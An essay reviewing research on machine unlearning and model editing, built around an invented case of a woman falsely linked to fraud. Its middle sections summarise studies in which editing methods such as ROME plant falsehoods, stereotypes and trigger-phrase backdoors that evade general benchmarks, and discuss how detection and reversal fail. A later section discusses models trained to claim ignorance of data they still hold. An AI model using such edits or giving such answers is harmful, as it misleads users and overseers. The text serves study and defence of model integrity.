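A developer can promise that its model doesn't contain certain information, or that the model won't give a certain answer. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) argue in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that people often confuse these promises, and that a developer can keep one without keeping the other. They define removal as eliminating the influence of particular training data on the weights, and the surest way to do this is to train a new model without the data. They class both model editing and output filters as ways of suppressing answers.

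Suppressing content in a model's output doesn't remove it from the model. Less obviously, a model can still produce content that was left out of its training data. A model trained without a particular telephone number can still produce it, because the model has learned from other numbers what telephone numbers look like. CommonCanvas, an image generator trained without copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, can still draw him, partly because he appears in some people's personal photographs.

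The same could happen to Velling. Suppose the developer removes every careless blog from the training data and trains a new model, which is the strongest form of removal available. The accurate newspaper reports still put her name near "fraud" and "convicted", and the new model may draw the same wrong conclusion as the bloggers did.

A user can also bring removed information back through the prompt. Bogen and colleagues describe a case in which a developer has removed all of one person's records, but the model has learned about the health of many similar people. Given that person's address and a few other details, the model might still correctly infer their medical condition.

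Removal also works only on identifiable documents. A developer can remove one paper on designing viruses, but not the general understanding a model builds from thousands of harmless ones. Blocking an answer instead requires some part of the system to recognise it. A filter that protects Velling needs her name on a list of people the chatbot must not connect with crime. She might reasonably dislike being on that list, particularly if it leaks.

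According to Bogen and colleagues, researchers usually judge unlearning by asking the model questions and checking whether the unwanted content appears. This only tests whether the content is suppressed, so a developer who reports a good result as proof of removal is claiming more than the test shows.

### Three senses of unlearning

Aslam and colleagues distinguish three things people may mean when they ask a machine to forget. The strongest is that the model never learned the information, or is now exactly as if it never had. Someone who objects to the model having the information at all needs this kind of forgetting. Aslam and colleagues compare this case to a state that secretly records where its citizens go. Even a perfect guarantee that nobody will ever use the records wouldn't answer the complaint that the state shouldn't have them.

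Retraining a model without the harmful content is expensive but possible. Stability AI removed explicit images from its training data and trained version 2.0 of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, from scratch. It kept the work of artists who had asked for their work to be removed. Older versions of the model still circulate online.

In the second sense, the model learned the information and later forgot it imperfectly. Aslam and colleagues draw on the philosopher Rima Basu, who argues that people can have a duty to forget when remembering would unfairly fix someone's identity, as remembering an old juvenile arrest might. Imperfect forgetting can be enough for someone who wants to move on and can live with a small chance that the past resurfaces. It is less suitable for Dorian, an invented character whose case resembles Velling's. Anonymous posts falsely accused Dorian of fraud, and a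 model learned the accusation before the posts disappeared from the web. Aslam and colleagues think he would expect complete removal, which current methods of adjusting a trained model can't guarantee.

In the weakest sense of removal, the model keeps the information but doesn't reveal it. For instance, GitHub's programming assistant Copilot sometimes reproduced public code almost exactly, so the company added a filter that blocks exact matches but didn't change the model. A working filter can be enough for someone who is harmed only when the model repeats the information to other people.

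The results from Holmov and colleagues put a ROME edit closer to the third kind of forgetting than the second, even though it changes the weights as the second kind does. This may be acceptable for Velling, because her reputation suffers when someone reads the accusation, and traces in the weights that never affect an answer do her little harm. The person with the private telephone number has a stronger claim to the first kind, because they object partly to the company having the number. Only the first kind offers much protection against dangerous know-how, because some people will try to recover it.

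Aslam and colleagues also argue that people may fairly demand more complete forgetting from machines than from each other. Nobody can be obliged to do the impossible, so it is unreasonable to demand that a friend completely forget an embarrassing evening. But a developer can retrain a model, so demanding that it forget something completely may be legitimate.

This shows that developers can't claim impossibility, but not that they must retrain whenever someone asks. Aslam and colleagues account for the expense by asking developers who choose a weaker kind of forgetting to explain publicly why the stronger kind isn't worth its cost. That seems to divide the burden fairly. Editing the current model would give Velling the weakest kind of forgetting this month, and filtering the next model's training data would give something nearer the strongest later.

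### What a developer can truthfully say

A developer who has made a ROME edit can't truthfully say that the claim has been deleted. The developer also can't truthfully promise that the model will never repeat it, because no test could support that promise. If the developer asks 1,000 questions, chosen at random from the kinds that people ask about Velling, and the accusation never appears, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000 (with 95% confidence, by a standard rule of thumb in statistics). At that rate, if 20,000 people ask about her, up to 60 of them might still read that she is a fraudster. The test supports no estimate for questions unlike those in the sample.

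An honest letter could tell Velling that:

- the developer changed the model on a certain date so that it gives a different answer;
- the accusation didn't appear in 1,000 test questions, which anyone can inspect;
- traces probably remain, and someone with the weights might be able to recover the accusation;
- copies that people downloaded before the change still contain it;
- the developer has excluded the blogs from the training data for its next model, if it really has.

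This is less comforting than "deleted", and a company's lawyers may not like it. But Velling can ask for a filter as well, warn an employer who uses an older copy, or check again in six months, which answers the objection that it would worry people over technical details they can't do anything about. If the developer tells her the claim is gone, she has no reason to take any of these steps. A developer that wants a shorter message could say that it has stopped the answer in its tests but can't promise that the information is gone.

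### Planting falsehoods and biases

Velling at least knows that someone edited the model. In 2021, the researchers who built the early editors warned that people could also use them to insert falsehoods. In *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether this works on five open-weight models of seven or eight billion weights. They compared ROME, fine-tuning of a single layer, and a method that puts the false statement in the prompt without changing the weights.

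Researchers planted two kinds of falsehood in language models. Some concerned everyday matters, such as the claim that vaccines contain microchips, and others used specialist terms, such as a false claim about bone cells. The researchers then asked each model the direct question, a reworded version, and a version with another name for the subject, such as "immunizations" for "vaccines".

After ROME edits planted everyday falsehoods in Llama3-8b, the model gave the planted answer to 90% of direct questions, up from 1%. It also gave that answer to 70% of reworded questions and 72% of questions that used another name for the subject. Specialist falsehoods were harder to spread. On average across the five models, ROME's planted answers appeared for 16% of the questions using another name when the falsehood was specialist, compared with 50% when it was everyday.

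Chen and colleagues also planted stereotypes, for example that the student who is bad at maths is female. They then described a girl and a boy and asked which was bad at maths. The right answer was that nobody could tell. After ROME edits, Llama3-8b gave the planted answer in 92% of the gender cases, up from 44%, and in every race case, up from 15%. Judging by the percentages, there were only about 25 cases of each kind, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the increases are large.

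When Chen and colleagues used ROME to plant one biased sentence about gender in Llama3-8b, the model gave more biased answers about race, religion and sexual orientation as well as gender. They averaged the results over five sentences, each planted separately. Putting the sentence in the prompt had much less effect on general bias than changing the weights.

### How little the edits showed

These edits barely changed the model's scores on ordinary tests. On a set of yes-or-no knowledge questions, Chen and colleagues found that Llama3-8b scored 62.4% before editing, 61.1% after a ROME edit that planted a falsehood and 62.0% after one that planted a bias. A ROME edit that corrected an error lowered the score slightly more, to 59.9%. Scores on a test of reasoning about sentences stayed at about 85% throughout. Chen and colleagues also report almost no change in school mathematics, but the unedited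 model's score of 99.6% is implausibly high for a model of this size, so that result deserves little weight.

They conclude that such attacks are stealthy and hard to defend against. The attacks are stealthy to someone who looks only at general test scores, but those tests were always unlikely to catch them, because a few thousand questions on all subjects will probably include none about the altered fact. A successful correction of Velling's record would be just as invisible on these tests, and people would consider that a good sign.

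The planted biases are also easier to detect than the general scores suggest, since Chen and colleagues found them with a standard set of questions about bias. A user who ran the same questions on the official model and a suspicious copy could notice the difference. A single planted falsehood is harder to find because the user has to guess its subject.

### Whether editing adds to the danger

Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that these findings point to a serious safety risk. Editing software is free, needs as little as one example per fact, and leaves most of the model's other behaviour unchanged. Researchers have already used it to plant falsehoods, biases and backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a secret trigger sets off. For example, a bank's model with a backdoor might approve any loan application that contains a certain phrase. Model-sharing websites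 don't verify how uploaders have altered their models. Users who receive a false answer tend to blame the technology rather than suspect an attack.

Youssef and colleagues imagine a publisher that advertises a model as good at summarising the news. The model may well be good at this, but it could also contain edits that favour a political party. Norah Welling, whose fraud conviction is real, could use the same trick to release a popular model with her conviction edited out.

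Youssef and colleagues answer the objection that edits damage models too badly to be useful to an attacker by pointing out that later versions of ROME avoid much of the damage. Others object that most people use commercial chatbots whose developers control the weights. Youssef and colleagues reply that journalists and organisations with private data often prefer models they can run themselves, and that an employee could secretly alter a commercial model. The risk from employees is speculative, but it is hard to rule out from outside the company.

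A harder objection is that fine-tuning already lets people do all this. Youssef and colleagues report that common forms of fine-tuning need hundreds or thousands of examples to change one fact, while ROME needs one. But experiments by Chen and colleagues suggest the gap is smaller. Fine-tuning a single layer planted everyday falsehoods with an average success rate of 60% on direct questions, compared with 74% for ROME. On questions that used another name for the subject, the two methods did about equally well for everyday falsehoods, and fine-tuning did twice as well for specialist ones. Fine-tuning was also as hard to notice as ROME in the general tests.

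Fine-tuning was erratic, succeeding on only 29% of direct questions with one version of Mistral, but an attacker can test both methods and use whichever works. So the objection largely succeeds against the claim that editing creates a new kind of danger. It doesn't show that the danger is small, because the same argument makes fine-tuned models suspect too. It mainly affects the choice of remedy, since restricting ROME would achieve little, while checking altered models would help whichever method was used. Youssef and colleagues also want checks to cover both fine-tuning and editing.

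### Detecting and tracing an edit

Much of the research on finding edits comes from the same group. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) describes simple classifiers trained to tell edited facts from unedited ones, using the model's internal activity and the probabilities of its answers. In tests on two models and four editing methods, the classifiers detected edits reliably even with little training data. The position paper is more cautious about this work, noting that edits made with a trained second network are still hard to detect, especially when the facts being tested differ from those in the training data.

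An investigator also needs a list of suspected facts. Velling could ask someone to check the claim about her, but a newspaper that downloads a model doesn't know which of millions of facts to check.

Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, tried to do without such a list. Their tracing method takes the edited matrix and works out which answer the editor inserted, without the original weights or the question. Their reversal method removes the strongest patterns from the matrix, where a ROME edit tends to be concentrated, and checks whether the model's next word matches the original model's. These are the results for single edits, with ranges across the models they tested:

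| Editing method | Planted answer identified | Original answer restored |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 91–99% | 63–94% |
| MEND | over 99% | over 70% |
| MEMIT | 66–91% | 55–75% |
| AlphaEdit | 2–3% | 64–81% |

The figures for ROME are impressive, but they depend on the investigator knowing which matrix someone edited. Tracing also requires a collection of known edits to the same model (the researchers used 600 for ROME), and it identifies only the new answer. An investigator who learned that someone had inserted "no offence" wouldn't know whether the edit cleared Velling, Welling or somebody else. A separate classifier predicted the kind of fact, such as a person's employer or birthplace. With 30 kinds to choose from, it was right 27% to 65% of the time, which is much better than guessing but not enough to identify most edits.

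Tracing almost completely failed on AlphaEdit. Youssef and colleagues think this is because AlphaEdit boosts the new answer less excessively than ROME does. The smaller boost makes a correction less disruptive, but it also means that better editing methods may leave less evidence.

### Reversing an edit

Reversal needs no training and no information about the edited fact, but the best number of patterns to remove varies greatly. It was between 10 and 15 for ROME, depending on the model, and 2,162 for AlphaEdit on LLaMA3. The researchers could find the best number because they had the original model's answers for comparison. An investigator without those answers would have to guess, and might remove too few patterns or too many.

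Reversal sometimes fails even with the best setting. After the researchers tried to reverse ROME edits in Qwen2.5, a model with 7 billion weights, it still gave the planted answer about a quarter of the time. In one example, it named Nissan as the maker of the BMW 5 Series. Reversal was also less successful when MEMIT had planted 1,000 facts at once, restoring 47% to 67% of the original answers.

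The researchers also looked for a general sign that someone had edited a model. They removed the strongest patterns one by one and counted how many different continuations the model produced for random passages of text. For GPT-J, the average was 2.5 with an edited matrix and 1.4 with an unedited one. For LLaMA3, the gap was smaller, 1.8 compared with 1.4. This approach is useful because it doesn't require suspecting a specific fact, but a difference between averages isn't enough to show that a particular model was edited.

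Tracing and reversing an edit is much easier for someone who has the original weights, because they can compare the two files number by number, see exactly what changed and put the old matrix back. This works well when a stranger has altered a famous model and uploaded the copy under a similar name, but not when a developer plants an edit before the first release, because the public has never seen the original. It also doesn't help much with the news-summarising model, since fine-tuning may have changed most of the weights for legitimate reasons. The figures in the table come from models that had not been altered in any other way, so they don't show how well tracing or reversal would work on that model.

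### When the edit was a correction

A tool that reverses edits can't distinguish justified edits from unjustified ones. It could restore the accusation if someone used it on the model that the developer corrected for Velling. The position paper mentions classifiers that try to separate ordinary updates from planted misinformation, bias and offensive text. Such a classifier may recognise the claim about microchips in vaccines, but it can't look up court records, so it can't determine that "no offence" is true of Velling and false of Welling.

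Attempts to prevent edits run into the same difficulty. When Holmov and colleagues kept their chosen positions switched off while ROME ran, its success rate fell from 98% to 38%. They suggest that developers could use this to lock a model before releasing it. This would make it harder to plant a falsehood with ROME, but also harder for an honest user to correct one. Youssef and colleagues propose models that only the holder of a secret key can edit without damaging them. This would stop outsiders from making usable edits, but only the key holder could make corrections, and users wouldn't be protected from a key holder who plants edits. If developers published a list of their corrections, an investigator could at least set those aside and concentrate on undisclosed changes.

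## Deciding which content is harmful enough to edit

The claim that Nora Velling was convicted of a crime is an easy edit target because it is false, it damages her, and court records can disprove it. Most other harmful content lacks at least one of these features, so a developer needs a way to decide what to change and what the model should output instead.

### Editing only what is false

The simplest rule is to edit only what is false. In 2021, Hase and colleagues proposed a similar rule for comparing editing methods, which was to judge them only by how well they correct a model's mistaken beliefs. That rule doesn't settle which edits people should make. Hase and colleagues also hoped that people would update moral beliefs, so they evidently didn't want to limit editing to falsehoods.

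There are still good reasons to use this rule to choose edit targets. It allows Velling's correction and rules out Norah Welling's attempt to erase a real conviction, no matter how strongly either of them complains. It also rules out inserting the claim that vaccines contain microchips, because that edit would replace a true answer.

The rule contains two demands. An editor should take out only falsehoods, and should never put one in. The second demand seems right for almost any content, but the first leaves a lot of harmful content alone:

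- A home telephone number is true, which is why it helps a stalker.
- Instructions for making a pathogen spread are most dangerous when they are correct.
- A slur asserts nothing that a record could disprove.
- A stereotype such as "surgeons are men" is false of all surgeons but may be true of most.
- A disputed historical claim may have no agreed true version to put in its place.

Stereotypes are hard to judge because a model can apply one without stating anything false. Suppose 70% of the surgeons in some country are men, and a model writes 1,000 short stories about surgeons there and calls every surgeon "he". Each story is plausible alone, but if the set matched the profession, about 300 would be about women. An editor could aim for that number, or for 500, which treats the sexes equally. The editor can't choose between these targets from statistics alone, because the choice depends on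 whether stories should describe the profession as it is.

The rule handles some historical and political disputes well. A one-word answer about which country Kashmir belongs to takes a side, but an edit would satisfy the rule if it made the model say that India and Pakistan have rival claims and each controls part of the region. Cases are harder when people disagree about whether a dispute is genuine. For example, a government that denies a well-documented massacre would benefit if a chatbot called the massacre "disputed". The editor has to weigh the evidence for such a claim, because counting the people who object would reward whoever objects most.

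Not every falsehood is worth an edit. If a model gives the wrong birthplace for a footballer who died in 1910, the error harms almost nobody, while an edit could make the model get other facts wrong. Some users also have good reason to ask about a false claim. A journalist investigating the careless blogs needs to know what they accused Velling of. The edit should stop the model from asserting the accusation, but it needn't prevent the model from reporting that the blogs made it.

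### Deleting and blocking

For true private facts, it helps to ask who should be able to get the information and under what conditions. Floridi (2023) argues in *Machine Unlearning* that for most of history people had to decide what to save, because recording anything took effort, but now they have to decide what to remove, because digital information accumulates by default. He calls the result a "delete culture", in which people remove information that is legal in itself, usually because it infringes someone's privacy or intellectual property.

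Floridi distinguishes deleting information, which makes it unavailable to everyone, from blocking it, which keeps it but makes it inaccessible to some people in some circumstances. After the 2018 scandal over the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, Britain's Information Commissioner required the company to delete the data it held. In 2014, by contrast, the European Union's highest court required Google to leave the financial history of a Spaniard, Mario Costeja González, out of its search results. The information stayed online, and people could still find it by searching from outside the EU or by disguising their location.

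Blocking is easy to apply and reverse, and it can vary by country, but determined users can get round it. Deletion is harder with a chatbot than it was with Cambridge Analytica, because a chatbot has no record to erase. When Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, the company blocked ChatGPT nationwide. Floridi hoped machine unlearning would offer real deletion, and imagined a "right to be unlearnt" alongside the right to be forgotten.

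A ROME edit combines the drawbacks of blocking and deletion. It probably leaves traces of the information in the weights, much as blocking leaves the information in existence, and it changes the answer for every user everywhere, as deletion does. It is therefore a poor tool for information that some people ought to have. A firm about to hire Norah Welling as an accountant has a good reason to learn about her conviction, while a neighbour may have none. After 20 years, even the firm's reason may be weak. Unlike an edit, a filter can take account of the country and the date.

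The telephone number is a simpler case, because hardly anyone needs to get it from a chatbot. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, consider privacy the most viable use of unlearning, since it involves specific, identifiable pieces of data. The developer should keep the number out of the next model's training data. In the meantime, a filter that blocks all private numbers would do less damage than editing the model separately for each person who complains.

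### The risks of easy removal

Even when the target is well chosen, a cheap way to remove content can change how developers behave. Hine, Novelli and colleagues (2024), in *Supporting Trustworthy AI Through Machine Unlearning*, are broadly in favour of unlearning, but they list several ethical risks:

- Developers may feel free to train on any data, on the grounds that they can remove it later.
- Companies may use removal to escape responsibility for data they should never have used, such as the child abuse images in LAION-5B, a collection that some developers used to train image generators.
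- People may make malicious requests that skew a model, for example by removing so much data about one group that the model under-represents it.
- Removal may make a model less accurate or more biased, and so harm the groups it was supposed to help.
- Attackers may exploit the process to run up computing costs or to find out whose data the model learned from.

Floridi called the first of these "overuse" and compared it to the way social media companies collect first and block later. Overuse is a particular concern with editing. If correcting the statement about Velling takes a few seconds, the developer has less reason to keep careless blogs out of the training data, and Velling bears the harm until she notices it.

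Floridi also warned that autocrats and criminals could misuse unlearning to remove acceptable information. Technical papers now carry similar warnings. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) names the suppression of politically sensitive information as a key risk, and *Replay What Matters* (2026) adds that people could use unlearning to obscure who is accountable. Floridi's third worry was that companies would underuse unlearning and choose blocking because it is cheap, even for information sensitive enough to need deletion.

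Hine and colleagues recommend six groups of remedies:

1. Accessibility: people can request removal easily and appeal if a company turns them down.
2. Transparency and record-keeping: developers explain the likely effects beforehand and keep a secure history of their datasets.
3. Accuracy: developers assess the effects on accuracy and bias, and set limits for each case.
4. Certifiability: users, regulators and auditors can verify that the removal worked.
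5. Cybersecurity: developers monitor the process for attacks.
6. Enforceability: regulators encourage unlearning, for example through certification schemes, without writing one particular technique into law.

Most of these six remedies would help Velling. The fourth is demanding because Hine and colleagues want proof that the resulting model closely resembles one that never saw the data. A ROME edit that leaves traces would probably fail that test. But the remedies mainly concern how to remove content well. A censor could provide a convenient form, keep good records and measure the accuracy of the remaining answers, and still remove things that people ought to be able to read.

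Hine and colleagues also give an example in which removal is the wrong remedy. In 2015, Google Photos labelled two Black people as "gorillas". Google responded by removing the "gorilla" category from search, and Apple did the same with its own software. This stopped the insult but did not fix the cause, a shortage of pictures of Black people in the training data. Similarly, if a language model describes every surgeon as "he" and the developer edits only its answers about surgeons, the model may still describe every pilot and judge as "he".

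### Dangerous knowledge with good uses

Dangerous know-how is true, and it may harm many people. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proposed unlearning as a way to reduce malicious use of models. Their benchmark uses multiple-choice questions to measure hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Their method, RMU, pushes the model's internal activity on those subjects towards random noise.

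Barez and colleagues doubt that this approach can do what people want from it. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Much hazardous knowledge is dual-use. A detailed account of a software vulnerability helps both the person who repairs it and the person who attacks it.
2. What makes a model dangerous is a capability, and a capability comes from combining many pieces of knowledge, most of them harmless alone.
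3. If a developer removes only the dangerous pieces, the model may reconstruct the capability from the rest, for example by assembling an attack on a computer from basic programming concepts.
4. If the developer removes the harmless pieces too, everyone who used them for something good loses out.

A made-up case shows why the third step is plausible. Suppose a dangerous procedure has three stages and the model can describe two ways of doing each, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 complete routes. Removing one way of doing one stage leaves four routes. To close them all, the developer has to remove both ways of doing at least one stage, and hospital laboratories may use both every day.

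Cooper and colleagues, in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, illustrate the fourth step with school chemistry. Removing all of it from a model would make some misuse harder, but they think it would probably remove far too much. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same problem inside the weights. Hazardous and benign tasks share vocabulary and lines of reasoning, so standard unlearning methods also damage benign science. The paper's method first maps the activity that benign questions from the same field produce, to separate it from the hazardous part. Like AlphaEdit, it presumably can't protect anything its sample misses.

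Barez and colleagues add that removal can leave blind spots. A model with no detailed understanding of security vulnerabilities may fail to notice one in the code it writes. They also suggest that a model that has unlearned one way of making a chemical weapon might produce another that is harder to detect. This last claim deserves some caution because their paper is a review and reports no experiment in which it happened, but the general argument about blind spots doesn't depend on it.

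### The case for removal

Supporters of removal can accept most of this and still disagree with the conclusion, because a barrier that stops most amateurs is worth having even if an expert can get past it, especially when the worst outcome is an epidemic.

The number of users also affects which content is harmful enough to edit. *No More, No Less* (2026) points out that more than a billion people use language models every day, so a very small risk from each conversation adds up. If only one user in 100 million wanted to cause an epidemic, a billion users would include ten such people.

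Some evidence also suggests that the usual alternative, refusing dangerous requests, works badly. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), safeguards did little to stop novices from using language models for dual-use biology tasks, and novices who used the models often matched or outperformed experts. The tasks were done on computers, so the results don't show that the novices could have done the laboratory work. But they do make it less plausible that a developer can leave all harmful content in the weights and rely on refusals.

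The best evidence for removal comes from O'Brien and colleagues, who filtered the training data and saw no loss of unrelated abilities. This suggests that removal doesn't have to ruin a model, but it is less reassuring for a vaccine researcher, who needs abilities closely related to the ones removed. Their stronger filter discarded 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training, and they deliberately erred on the side of removing too much.

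She could partly make up for this by giving the filtered model the papers she is working on, since O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models can still use information in the prompt. They treat this as a weakness, because an attacker can do the same. It is also an advantage, because the researcher probably already has the right papers, while an attacker has to find and select them first.

Other proposals give different users different levels of access. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes a way to confine dual-use knowledge to a small set of weights during training. The developer can then remove those weights and release two models, a full one for trusted users and a reduced one for everyone else. *No More, No Less* proposes reversible limits on how much of a model's capability each user can use. *Mark, Don't Erase*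 (2026) trains a model to give hazardous answers only after a special marker, which the developer's software can insert but ordinary users can't.

In Floridi's terms, the last two block knowledge rather than delete it. They suit a hosted chatbot, where the company controls access. They offer little protection once a model is open-weight, because anyone who downloads it can insert the marker. For an open-weight model, removal before release looks like the better choice if the knowledge is narrow and the possible harm is catastrophic. The argument from dual use is stronger against broad removals than against narrow ones. *BioTIER* (2026) criticises safety measures that refuse whole categories of biology out of caution, and a filter that removed whole categories would deserve the same criticism.

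### Why a model may need offensive material

Offensive content raises the opposite worry, that a model trained without it will be less useful against abuse. A model that had never encountered such material couldn't help a moderator decide whether a comment contains a coded insult, or explain to a woman what a stranger shouted at her in the street. It also couldn't help a pupil who asks what happened in a genocide, because the answer has to include the killing and often the words the killers used for their victims.

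Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. A chatbot that insults a football fan with a slur uses the word, while one that explains the slur to someone only mentions it. Most people who want to remove slurs from a model object to their use, but removing the model's knowledge of a slur would prevent both use and mention.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested how offensive training text affects a model. They trained models of about one billion weights on clean web text mixed with posts from 4chan, a notoriously abusive forum. The posts made up between 0% and 25% of the total, and the amount of clean text stayed constant so that any difference came from the 4chan posts. The more 4chan text a model was trained on, the better it recognised toxic statements. A moderate amount also slightly improved its general knowledge. They cite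 a 2023 study which found that filtering out toxic text made models worse at identifying toxicity and at most kinds of question answering.

Their more surprising result concerns detoxification. These are the average toxicity scores of the models' writing on one set of prompts, where 0 is best and 100 is worst:

| Treatment after training | Clean data only | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
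| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering leaves a model's weights unchanged and pushes its internal activity away from toxicity as it generates text. Without any treatment, the model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the model trained on clean data, but with every treatment in the table it was less toxic. The benefit of steering peaked at about 10% 4chan data and shrank beyond that.

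Li and colleagues think that a model with more examples of toxicity represents it more separately from other things. They measure the overlap, or "entanglement", of a concept i as

E = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|

where vᵢ is the direction of that concept in the model's internal activity, and vⱼ runs through the directions of all the others. Each direction has length 1. Suppose the direction for toxicity overlaps with the direction for grief by 0.8. Pushing the activity 10 units away from toxicity then also moves it 8 units away from grief, and the model may become unable to write a decent letter of condolence. If the overlap is 0.2, the unwanted movement is only 2 units. In very small test models, overlap fell as the researchers added more examples of a rare kind of text.

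This is good evidence that removing offensive text from training can backfire, but it has limits. The models were tiny by current standards. Strong steering made the 4chan model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, although weak steering made it only slightly worse. The researchers didn't test factual editing or DINM, and the gain from supervised fine-tuning was small. Above all, the benefit lasts only while the treatment stays in place. Someone who downloads the model and switches off the steering gets the more toxic version, so the case for including abusive text is stronger for a hosted chatbot than for an open-weight model.

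### Whose speech gets removed

Detoxification can also harm the people it is supposed to protect. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) used automatic tests and human judges to compare how well detoxified models continued different kinds of text. The models became less useful for African-American English and for text that mentioned minority groups.

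Researchers trace the failure to misleading patterns in the data that teach a system what toxicity looks like. Abusive posts often name the group they attack, so a system can learn to treat the name as a sign of abuse. A gay man who mentions his husband might then get a worse answer than a straight man with the same question, even though he has insulted nobody. The developer would probably still count the edit as a success because the toxicity score fell.

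The 2021 study tested the methods of that time, so current methods may do better. But the problem could recur whenever a developer uses an automatic toxicity score to choose what to remove. This risk is another reason to target abusive uses of words rather than the words themselves, and to check the results with speakers of the dialects and members of the groups concerned.

### What should take the place of removed content

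An edit always changes what the user reads instead, and the replacement can be more or less honest. There are four main candidates:

| Replacement | Example | When it is honest | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | "Velling gave evidence for the prosecution." | Someone has checked it | The editor guessed |
| Admission of ignorance | "I don't know his telephone number." | The model can't produce the number | The edit only suppresses it |
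| Refusal | "I don't give out private numbers." | It gives the real reason | It invents a reason |
| Softened version | "He shouted an ethnic insult." | Readers can see what is missing | It hides what happened |

A correction is best for a falsehood because the user learns more from it. But if someone asks only about Velling's career, mentioning that no court ever convicted her of fraud will make them wonder why it came up. The model should describe her career, and deny the accusation only if asked about it.

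Barez and colleagues describe a common unlearning method that trains a model to answer sensitive questions with a fixed sentence such as "I don't know". They call this refusal data, but refusing to answer is different from claiming not to know. A person who knows a number and claims not to is lying, and a model trained this way gives the user a similarly false impression if the number can still be recovered from its weights. The difference matters most to the number's owner, who may conclude that the company no longer has it.

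A refusal is more honest, because users know that they are not getting everything. Floridi imagines a chatbot that declines to discuss González's finances and explains that a court decision prevents it. But users can infer from that explanation that there was something to hide. A developer can avoid this by making the chatbot refuse the same question about everyone. If it declines to give any private person's telephone number, including numbers it never learned, users learn nothing about a particular person from the refusal. This works less well for careers and convictions, because users often have good reasons to ask about those.

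Some researchers have also tried replacing true information with false information. *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Hossain and Kagal, 2025) describes attempts to make a model forget some of the invented authors it had learned about. The study compared three replacements: the word "dummy", an incorrect answer, and an "avoidant" answer. For a question about one author's popular books, the incorrect answer named a made-up cookery book. The avoidant answer was a claim to have no information, along with a recommendation of *Pride and Prejudice*.

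Forgetting counted as sufficient if a statistical test couldn't distinguish the edited model from one never trained on text about those authors. Only two combinations of method and answer type passed. ROME passed with "dummy" as the answer, but the model's score on everything else fell to 0.153, compared with 0.614 for the model never trained on that text. IKE, which only puts examples in the prompt, passed with incorrect answers and scored 0.473. No method passed with avoidant answers.

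The combination that best balanced forgetting and usefulness gave users falsehoods. The test measures how closely a model resembles one without the information, and doesn't account for honesty. This hurts nobody when the authors are invented, but if they were real, a reader would look for a book that doesn't exist, and an author would find a cookery book she didn't write attributed to her.

The most serious argument for false answers concerns weapons. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* observes that a refusal often hinders people less than a plausible but incorrect answer does. This makes sense, since attackers who are refused know to look elsewhere, while a false protocol wastes their time. But an edited model gives the same false answer to everyone, including a technician who asks how to store a dangerous sample safely and could be hurt by following it. Once researchers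 learned that a model contained deliberate errors, they would also have reason to distrust all its answers about biology. A refusal seems better even though it hinders attackers less.

Softened versions of harmful content need the most care because they can mislead even when every sentence is true. Replacing a slur with "an ethnic insult" is harmless, since readers can see that the model has left out a word and can ask for it. Describing a massacre as "unrest in which people died" is accurate but leaves out who killed whom. Readers of that description think they already have the answer, so they don't know to look for another source, as they would after a refusal.

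## Who changes models now, and on what authority

Nora Velling can't edit a commercial chatbot herself, so she has to persuade somebody who controls its weights, or somebody with power over that person. In real cases, the decision-makers are developers and their owners, companies that download and alter models, governments, and the courts and regulators that hear individuals' complaints. They mostly rely on further training, written instructions or filters, and hardly any of them use factual editing. Outsiders often can't tell which method was used.

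### Developers and their rules

A developer needs nobody's permission to change a model it owns, but some developers publish rules on how they do so. In its Model Spec, first published in 2024, OpenAI asks its models to treat disputed questions objectively by default and not to pursue an agenda. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks for even-handed answers on contested political topics. Both companies pursue these aims mainly by training models on examples and feedback, not by editing single facts.

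Published rules give users something to appeal to. If a company has a rule against taking sides in territorial disputes, and its chatbot gives a one-word answer when asked which country Kashmir belongs to, a user can cite the rule and call the answer a fault. But the company wrote the rule, can rewrite it, and is usually the only party able to find out why the chatbot broke it.

A rule can also cover less than people expect. OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to refuse requests for private or sensitive information about people, even when a search engine would find it. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), OpenAI claimed that this worked 98% of the time for one model and 100% for the other, but didn't corroborate the figures. OpenAI also didn't measure how often the models disclosed opinions or rumours about someone,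 so the rule did more to protect Velling's home address than her reputation.

### Musk's plan to rewrite what Grok learns

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in public replies to unrelated questions on X, Musk's social network. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before every conversation, and started publishing those instructions.

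In June, Grok told a user that right-wing political violence in America had been more frequent and deadly since 2016. Musk called this false and accused Grok of parroting the established media. A few days later he announced that xAI would use the next Grok to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors", and retrain on the result. He also asked X users to send "divisive facts" for the training.

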